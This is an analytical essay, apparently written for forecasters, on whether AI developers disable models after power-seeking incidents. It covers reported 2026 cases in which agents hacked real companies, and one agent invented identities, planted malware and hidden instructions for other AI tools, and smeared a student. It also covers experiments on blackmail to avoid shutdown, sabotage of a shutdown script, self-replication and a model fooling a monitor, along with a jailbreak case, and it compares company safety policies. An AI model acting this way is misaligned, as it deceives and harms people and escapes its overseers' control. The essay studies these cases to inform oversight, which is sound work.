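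Google informed the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Google won't name the version of Gemini, so outsiders can't check whether it is still running. But Google's head of security engineering said the model had "acted appropriately", and if Google shares that view, it has no reason to shut the model down. The Meta and Google cases both pass the behaviour test because they involved unrequested attacks on real companies, but they fail the response test on the available evidence.

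Some unauthorised acts aren't on FRI's list. The programmer Willison (2026), who keeps a log of such incidents, quotes a New York Times report from October that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Filling in a public form isn't hacking, so the case fails the behaviour test unless the agents were trying to deceive officials into doing something for them.

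### Fake identities in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran two hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs.

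Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. At least one such action occurred in about 21% of AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 and about 3% of its 35 runs of Sol. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 found a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a change that contained malware. To get the change accepted, it looked up the project's maintainers and wrote to them as several people it had invented. It also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools.

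A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. The agent then tried to discredit him from a second account (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*). According to the technical report Willison quotes, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the second account would look independent. The maintainer rejected the change.

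AISI had told the agent to solve a hacking problem, and had neither told it to deceive anyone nor forbidden it from doing so. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, which probably encouraged it to look outside the exercise. But AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The case meets FRI's item on manipulation and the narrower one in the redraft, because the agent used deceit to get access to other people's software.

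AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which built the models, kept them in use, so the case fails the response test. The case for a yes is stronger under the question's title on Manifold and Metaculus, although AISI only cut off its own access.

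### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew both from all users three days later because the US government had just put them under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

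The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that much weaker models could do the same. The reason for the suspension fails the behaviour test because the model was answering people's requests and hadn't pursued anything by itself.

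The suspension comes much closer to meeting the response test. Both models almost certainly cost more than $5 million, and FRI's criteria cover a developer that acts under compulsion. The suspension fits the loose reading of "disable", since all customers lost access, but it may not fit the strict one, because Anthropic kept testing the model and built a new filter for it. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, but not its American ones.

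Anthropic runs its hacking tests before releasing a model, so Mythos 5 had probably published its malicious package before 9 June. If so, Anthropic disabled the model after it had hacked a real company, which meets the literal criteria, at least on the loose reading of "disable". But nobody at Anthropic knew about the hack until late July, so it can't have influenced the suspension.

The suspension is therefore a disputed yes, but a very weak one, because a forecaster would learn nothing from it about whether developers shut down power-seeking systems.

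### Tests that led to no shutdown

Researchers had seen several of the listed behaviours in experiments before any of these incidents. The experiments differ in whether the model chose the behaviour or followed instructions, which affects their results on the behaviour test.

#### Blackmail

Anthropic researchers led by Aengus Lynch published the best-known experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. They put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

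Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but the researchers arranged the emails to leave few other options. The redraft excludes the case because the executive didn't exist, and the case is disputed under FRI's text. To test whether the models were just playing along with a story, the researchers sorted runs by whether Opus 4 had written that the situation seemed real or staged. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs it called real and 7% of those it called a test. One would expect the opposite if the model misbehaved only because it recognized the fiction, though a model's stated beliefs are unreliable evidence, as the Mythos 5 case shows.

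Opus 4 stayed on sale after the study appeared. Anthropic changed how it trained later models. *Anthropic's Claude AI Achieves Breakthrough on Misalignment* (Baruo, 2026) reports the company's claim that the rate had fallen from 96% to almost zero in its newest models by May 2026.

#### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked models to solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. The model could edit the shutdown script. In results published in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown. A later version of the study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, included newer models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4,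 and the rate reached 97% in some conditions.

The models had been told to finish the problems, so much of the resistance may reflect a conflict between two instructions, and the large drop in o3's resistance supports this. But o3 still disobeyed a direct instruction in 7% of runs. Under FRI's wording, interfering with the script counts as a step to get around a user's attempt to curtail the system. It is less clear whether it counts under the redraft. The script worked, so it was in a sense a real safeguard, but it existed only for the experiment and protected nobody. OpenAI kept selling o3.

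#### Self-replication

Tests of self-replication usually tell a model to copy itself and measure whether it *can*. *RepliBench* (2025), by AISI researchers led by Sid Black, divides the job into 20 kinds of task, including buying computing power, passing identity checks, stealing weights and keeping a copy running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and in nine when only the hardest versions were counted. It did well at renting machines but badly at passing strict identity checks.

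In December 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models with public weights had made working copies of themselves on the same machine, Meta's in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. This is much easier than escaping from a guarded data centre, because anyone with access to a model's files can copy them.

The testers in both studies had asked for the copying or its component steps, so these tests don't meet the criteria under the sensible reading of "autonomously". They are useful for measuring what a model could do if it chose to. Developers have since far surpassed the models tested, so the failures in *RepliBench* are weak evidence of today's limits. None of the developers withdrew a model because of these results.

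#### Whether the models should have stayed in use

The best argument for keeping these models is that the test settings were contrived. An office agent would rarely find evidence of an affair and of its own planned shutdown in the same inbox, and researchers had removed the harmless options. The models of 2024 and 2025 also weren't capable enough to do much with what they gained. A model that edits a shutdown script but can't keep a copy of itself running elsewhere is easy to stop by other means. Developers can also often train a fault out, as Anthropic seems to have done with blackmail.

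The incidents of 2026 weaken each of these arguments. AISI's exercise wasn't designed to provoke deceit, yet an agent invented people to put pressure on a stranger. By then, the models could also carry out real attacks, some of which took more than a day of continuous work. As for training, Anthropic was reporting almost no blackmail in the same spring that its models were breaking into companies. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

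Newer models behave better in testing but still take severely harmful actions. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The later models acted only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the rate outside simulations could be much lower. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing when it was false, and its reasoning fooled one of the automated monitors that Anthropic later tried on the transcript.

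On balance, the experiments alone did not justify withdrawing a model in 2025, and better training was a proportionate response. Continuing to supply Mythos 5 without its filters is much harder to justify, because the model attacked real targets in tests by two organisations.

### The verdicts

The last column gives the answer to the FRI question for each case.

| Case | Behaviour test | What the developer did | Response test | Answer |
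|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME mines cryptocurrency | Passes, though the amount and purpose are unclear | Trained it further | Fails | No |
| Four Anthropic models hack real organisations | Passes | Paused hacking tests and some training | Fails on the strict reading | No |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacks a company | Passes | Opened an investigation | Fails | No |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | Passes | Helped to change the tests | Fails | No |
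| Mythos 5 uses fake identities in AISI's test | Passes | Kept it in use, while AISI cut its own access | Fails | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended | Fails for the jailbreak, but Mythos 5 had probably hacked a company already | Withdrew both for about 18 days under a government order | Passes only if "after" needs no causal link | Disputed yes, very weak |
| Blackmail experiment | Disputed, because simulated | Kept the model on sale and trained later ones differently | Fails | No |
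| Shutdown-resistance experiment | Passes on FRI's wording, doubtful on the redraft | Kept the model on sale | Fails | No |
| Self-replication tests | Fails, because testers asked for it | Kept the models in use | Fails | No |

At least seven models in the table did something on FRI's list to a real machine or person, and no developer is known to have disabled any of them for it. The behaviour test is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole question resolves yes. How often developers disable models after such incidents is a better basis for estimating the chance of another shutdown than how often the incidents occur.

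Developers mostly blamed the test. In every case of real hacking except ROME's, the model was in a hacking exercise without its usual filters, and a company could plausibly argue that its customers used something safer. OpenAI locked away its research model, which had no customers. Anthropic has announced no such step against its own research model, which had apparently never been released either. The scale of the incidents probably explains this difference better than the lack of customers does. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, whereas Anthropic's model worked alone, broke into one company and stopped.

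## What a developer loses and gains by disabling a system

A developer with a misbehaving model has to compare the harm it could prevent by disabling the model with the cost of doing without it. Suppose the model has probability p of causing damage H if it stays in use, and the probability falls to q if the developer disables it at cost C. Disabling is worthwhile when

(p − q) × H > C

The benefit of a shutdown depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the risk was beforehand. If a model has already copied itself to a stranger's server, switching off the original may reduce the risk very little, because the copy keeps running.

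Nobody knows p or H with any precision. C is easier to estimate because a finance department can report what the model earned last week, so the cost probably gets more weight in the decision than it should.

### The costs

Lost revenue is the most obvious cost. In its October 2026 IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A developer that takes a model offline loses the model's sales but must still pay these fixed costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one set of computing deals will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. The developer can recover some of the loss by using the idle processors for research or to run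 an older model.

Anthropic could afford a shutdown, though its profits would suffer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If its costs stayed the same, losing a tenth of its revenue would wipe out about nine-tenths of its operating profit. But it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover the lost revenue for years.

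A developer that holds back a model may lose its lead over rivals as well as sales. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A business that rebuilds its software around a rival's model during such a delay has little reason to switch back.

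The developer also loses a tool, since AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the company. If Anthropic took its best model away from its staff, they would have to work with a weaker one or write more of the code themselves.

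The money already spent on training shouldn't count as a loss from disabling a system. If a company spent $500 million on a model, that money is gone whether or not the model runs. The company gives up the model's future earnings, which are already counted as lost revenue, so adding the training bill would count the same loss twice. Managers may still find it hard to disable a model they have just paid for.

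### The benefits

The main benefit of disabling a system is preventing harm, most of which would have fallen on people other than the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawsuits make a developer pay for some of the damage, but victims may never learn whose model attacked them or be able to prove that the developer was careless.

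Damage can also exceed what a developer can pay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's cash would not cover $300 billion, so even a perfect court system couldn't make the company weigh the full loss.

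A serious incident would hurt the whole industry as well. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors an incident involving any leading developer's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This risk gives each developer a good reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to shut down its own model, because it would bear the whole loss from the shutdown and share the benefit with its competitors.

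Restraint can help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi goes further and argues that all the leading developers spend so little on safety that spending more would be in their own interest.

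The effect on customers is less clear. A bank doesn't want its supplier's model to hack anyone, but it also doesn't want to lose access to the model suddenly. A developer that gives notice and offers a substitute should lose less trust than one that cuts everyone off. Acting before a government intervenes may also let a developer choose the timing and terms, which Anthropic couldn't do when an export order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

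### Three ways to respond

A developer that decides to act can disable the model without replacing it, fall back to the previous model, or patch the new one and keep it running.

Falling back to an older model usually harms a developer much less than leaving customers with nothing, because the older model can do most of the same work. It also counts as disabling for the FRI question, as long as all use of the newer model stops. But the older model may have the same fault to some degree, particularly if the developer trained both models similarly.

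A patch might be further training, a filter, or tighter limits on what agents can access. It costs little, and customers may barely notice it. But it reduces the risk only if the developer has understood the fault, and the evidence that it worked usually comes from the developer's own tests. Patching a model and keeping it in use does not meet the response test.

### A worked example

A company's run rate is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was $47 billion in May 2026 and about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At the October rate, a week's revenue is about $1.56 billion.

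If falling back to an older model as a precaution cost Anthropic 10% of its revenue, the company would have lost about $90 million a week in May and would lose about $156 million a week in October, an increase of over 70% in five months. The cost will rise more slowly if revenue growth slows, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes that the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

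A one-week loss of $156 million is worth accepting if disabling the system removes a 1.6% chance of $10 billion in damage. If the possible damage is $300 billion, removing a 0.05% chance is enough. If the older model is good enough that the company loses only 2% of its revenue, removing a 0.3% chance of $10 billion in damage is enough.

The comparison between the three options takes a few more assumptions. Take a period of 30 days, the minimum in the response clause proposed earlier, during which Anthropic would earn about $6.7 billion at the October rate. The other figures are invented:

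- A patch loses 1% of revenue and halves the risk.
- Falling back loses 10% of revenue and removes nine-tenths of the risk.
- Disabling the model without a replacement loses 50% of revenue and removes all of the risk.

The table adds the lost revenue to the remaining expected damage. The lowest total in each row is the best choice for everyone taken together.

| Risk over 30 days if nothing changes | Carry on | Patch | Fall back | Disable without a replacement |
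|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $20 billion in damage | $0.20bn | **$0.17bn** | $0.69bn | $3.33bn |
| 10% chance of $20 billion | $2.00bn | $1.07bn | **$0.87bn** | $3.33bn |
| 1% chance of $300 billion | $3.00bn | $1.57bn | **$0.97bn** | $3.33bn |
| 10% chance of $300 billion | $30.00bn | $15.07bn | $3.67bn | **$3.33bn** |

If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, then in every row the option that minimizes its own losses is one step milder than the best one. It carries on in the first row, patches in the second and third, and falls back in the fourth. The people running the company could make these choices without being reckless or dishonest, simply by counting the company's own losses correctly.

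The result also depends heavily on how well the patch works. If a patch removed nine-tenths of the risk, as falling back does in the example, patching would always be the better choice because the developer would lose less. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it defended keeping GPT-5.6 Sol on sale. Much of the disagreement about whether to disable a model is therefore about whether to believe the developer's tests of its patch.

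A short shutdown also gives the developer time to find out how large the risk is, a benefit the table leaves out. Sales losses end when the model comes back, but some kinds of damage from leaving it on would be permanent. If a developer can't tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, it can switch the model off for a week, study it, and then decide. This makes the first week offline more valuable than the tenth, which is a good reason to expect many brief shutdowns and few long ones.

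### Models with no customers

The estimated cost is much lower if the model is unreleased. A prototype that nobody intends to sell earns nothing, so disabling it mainly slows research. Suppose that losing the prototype slows a company's research by 10% for 30 days, which delays its next product by three days. If that product would raise revenue by 20%, the delay costs about $133 million at Anthropic's October revenue rate. That is a fifth of the cost of falling back from a released model for the same 30 days.

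Disabling a model that is about to go on sale would cost more than withdrawing one that already has customers, provided a good older model can replace the withdrawn one. If disabling the unreleased model delays its launch by eight weeks, and the launch would have raised revenue by the same 20%, the company gives up about $2.5 billion.

An unreleased model isn't necessarily safer, since it often runs without a product's safeguards. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack posed a high risk, and OpenAI had little to lose by shutting it down. On these figures alone, one would expect OpenAI to lock that model away and keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which is what it did.

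### Past withdrawals

AI companies have withdrawn products quickly when the fault was public and withdrawal cost them little. Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch and later apologised. Tay was a free experiment, so Microsoft lost no sales by ending it and avoided further bad publicity.

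OpenAI had much more to lose with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter its users. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes the updated model as "absurdly sycophantic", with uncritical praise even for ideas that might be reckless or dangerous. Users posted examples over the weekend, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It later admitted that it had released the update even though some of its testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, because other tests and trials with users looked good.

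OpenAI could respond within three days because it could return to a version that its customers had been happy with the week before. It lost almost nothing by going back, and it pleased the people who were complaining. Neither Tay's abuse nor GPT-4o's flattery is on FRI's list of behaviours, and OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o, so the second case was a repair rather than a shutdown.

In August 2025, by contrast, customers pressed OpenAI to restore a model. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August. Many users protested, some because the new model disrupted their work and others because they had grown attached to the old one's personality. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it returned within a week. OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, the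 company said, only about 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

That episode shows how quickly users' anger can reverse a withdrawal, even when a newer model is available. It is weaker evidence about a shutdown for safety, because OpenAI had no safety reason to give in August 2025. Telling customers that a model has been breaking into other companies would probably persuade some of them to accept a shutdown. But the people most attached to the model may be the least willing to believe the claim, and they would have reason to prefer a patch that let them keep using it.

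Embarrassment or complaints triggered all three decisions, and everyone could see the problem on their own screen. Power-seeking behaviour is often much less visible. When an agent takes a stranger's credentials, the customers who pay for the model may notice nothing wrong, so the developer can expect far more complaints if it withdraws the model than if it keeps it available.

### Competition as a reason not to stop

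A developer may accept that disabling its best model is right but refuse to do so unless its rivals do the same. If it acts alone, it falls behind them, and the world is little safer if their models have the same fault. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have turned this problem into a model of a race between two players, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. There are four possible outcomes:

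- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses and the other player sprints to catch up.

The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer agreements there are that both players would keep. Statements such as Donald Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" are therefore unhelpful, because a player who believes that winning is everything has little reason to slow down. The last outcome ends when the player who is behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse than they did before.

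This argument is much stronger against halting all of a company's work than against disabling one model. A developer that falls back to its previous model for a month can go on training the next one. It may lose a few weeks of its lead, which is serious if rivals are close but rarely decides a race. The argument is more convincing if the disabled model was doing much of the company's research, because every week without it also delays all later models.

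### Whether developers would stop

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 blog post that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. He imagined a company whose models already do nearly all of its research. One of them tries to send its weights out of the company, and staff who fear a plot want to shut it down. Their colleagues reply that models do strange things for many reasons, and that one odd run among an enormous number of normal ones proves little. If the company stopped using the AI, it would lose almost its entire workforce.

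Shlegeris's argument can hold even if everyone acts in good faith. A single escape attempt could come from a model that wants to escape, one that is imitating a story, or one that misunderstood its task. Researchers may be unable to tell which before a decision is due. Someone who wants to keep the model running then has a reasonable argument for doing so, and also a large financial interest in that argument being right.

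Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a "catch-then-shut-down plan", under which a developer stops using a model once it has caught the model trying to escape. It treats this as a plausible policy, while acknowledging that it may seem an absurdly weak thing to ask of a company. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* instead argues for planning for cases where developers knowingly deploy scheming models.

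Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are more pessimistic. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, they write that companies have dismissed planned escapes by blaming artificial tests or by saying the AI was too incompetent to succeed. The second excuse is worse, because the companies are working hard to make their next models more competent. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that as long as companies respond this way, only the models' limited abilities prevent an escape.

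Companies do tend to dismiss incidents as artificial, and sometimes they are right, as they were about many of the contrived experiments of 2024 and 2025. But a company can always find something artificial about the latest incident, so its explanations would be more convincing if it had said beforehand what kind of incident would make it stop.

Amodei's September essay is the best evidence against the pessimists, because he takes the Hugging Face attack seriously. He thinks every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. He writes that it would be easy, but a mistake, to dismiss the attack because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, or to treat it as one company's failure. His other reason for slowing down is that AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress much faster since the summer.

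However, his remedy is to slow development, which he says doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic committed to only the first of his three steps, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The other two require coordination among companies and then among governments. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that a developer acting alone would sacrifice some.

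Critics also doubt Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. A leader does gain if everyone keeps their current position. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace for others, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

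By November Anthropic had gone a little further on its own, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no safety incident had caused it, and that smaller research projects were continuing. Dozens of engineers had already moved to safety, security and related work. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new models since mid-October.

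Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one, so they can't confirm the delay. The blog still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had told investors about it in October and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it's hard to know what investors thought of the delay.

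Another objection is that a pause by one company is temporary. The forum post *stop ai now* argues that the pause gives a developer a few months, or perhaps a few years, to solve problems that nobody fully understands, and then the race resumes. This is a strong argument against relying on such pauses to make AI safe. It matters less for a decision about one faulty model, because a few weeks may be enough to find the fault and decide whether a repair will hold.

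Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei never explains how the company would notice. The blogger thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't. This fits the company's record in 2026, when it gave up weeks of training but kept supplying Mythos 5 to partners after the model had attacked real targets.

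The short pauses of 2026 refute only the most pessimistic claim, that developers will never stop anything. OpenAI locked away a model because of what it had done, which Yudkowsky and Soares's account would not predict. But the model had no customers, and the evidence against it was overwhelming. Most of the other pauses delayed training or testing, while the models that had misbehaved stayed in use. Anthropic's six-week delay may have cost it a good deal, but no incident prompted it and no one lost access to a running model.

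Shlegeris's scenario, in which the model is valuable, the evidence is ambiguous and rivals are close, therefore remains untested. A real test would require a best-selling model to attack someone during ordinary use, with its safeguards on and no older model nearly as good. If the developer then took that model offline for a month, the pessimists would have to change their minds.

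## When company policy or law would require a shutdown

FRI's criteria include a shutdown that a developer carries out "under compulsion by a regulatory authority". Very few authorities could compel one at the end of 2026. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model from the EU market, and the US government has forced one withdrawal through export controls. State laws in California and New York require developers to report some incidents but don't let officials order a shutdown. In their own policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google base their strictest rules on a model's capabilities, and none of them has promised to disable a model because of something it did.

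### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Anthropic came closest to promising a shutdown in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

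One early trigger resembled an item on FRI's list, but a model only had to be able to copy itself and survive without human help, not actually do it. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. The current list of thresholds doesn't mention self-copying.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, adds that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and accepts that the company had made them look more binding than they were. Like other arguments from competition, the policy's argument is a better reason against promising to halt all development than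 against promising to shut down a single model that has attacked someone.

The threshold closest to power-seeking now covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic plans to describe such systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Misbehaviour is evidence for these reports but doesn't trigger a halt. Anthropic therefore broke no rule in this policy by continuing to supply Mythos 5 to partners after the model had hacked real targets.

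Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead with a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The decision needs approval from both bodies only if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk its rivals already create.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

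- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It will delay until it matches them.

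A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, probably because of automation.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. METR had already calculated from an unredacted Anthropic report that progress was running at 1.97 times the baseline, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations doubted that Anthropic had met the threshold by July.

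Reaching the most serious threshold in its own policy commits Anthropic to security research, fuller logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports, but doesn't require it to shut down any model. Its two promises to delay don't seem to apply either, because OpenAI and Google are close behind and Anthropic would struggle to show that all its competitors are safe.

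Anthropic can also pause when its policy doesn't require it. On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This doesn't bear on the FRI question, because holding back new models doesn't disable one that has misbehaved.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

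The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the strictest rule of the three policies. The framework ranks models by their abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. Because the level depends on ability, a model that has never misbehaved can reach it, and the rule might not cover a less capable model that could attack a company.

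The framework also calls for safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, points out that only hacking ability triggers them. When critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, it replied that high hacking ability triggers them only if the model can also work alone for long periods. Fortune (2026) observed that the models in the Hugging Face attack, which reportedly ran by themselves for days, would seem to meet both conditions. Even when both conditions are met, the rule requires better safeguards, not a shutdown.

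An internal safety group makes recommendations under the framework, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026, shortly after the attack, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider bypassing its own rules to release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

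In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. It also made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, and this monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. The model that escaped had never been monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the clearest behavioural trigger. Its staff must pause flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule stops agents, not the model, so following it would satisfy the FRI question only on the loose reading of "disable". Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

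### Google's level for stealthy models

Google names the danger more directly than the others. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its rules to models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" the models' operations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a warning level for a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

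At that level, Google periodically reassesses the risk. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google considers past incidents in its assessment, and a new incident can lead it to revisit that assessment. Google has to judge the risk acceptable before releasing a model or putting it to risky internal use, but not before developing it further.

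The decision belongs to an "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't identify. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reasonably calls the governance section thin and says the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Google may also conclude that its model adds little risk of misuse if a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections.

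Google "aims" to tell governments if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The framework did not require Google to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies.

### What the European Commission can order

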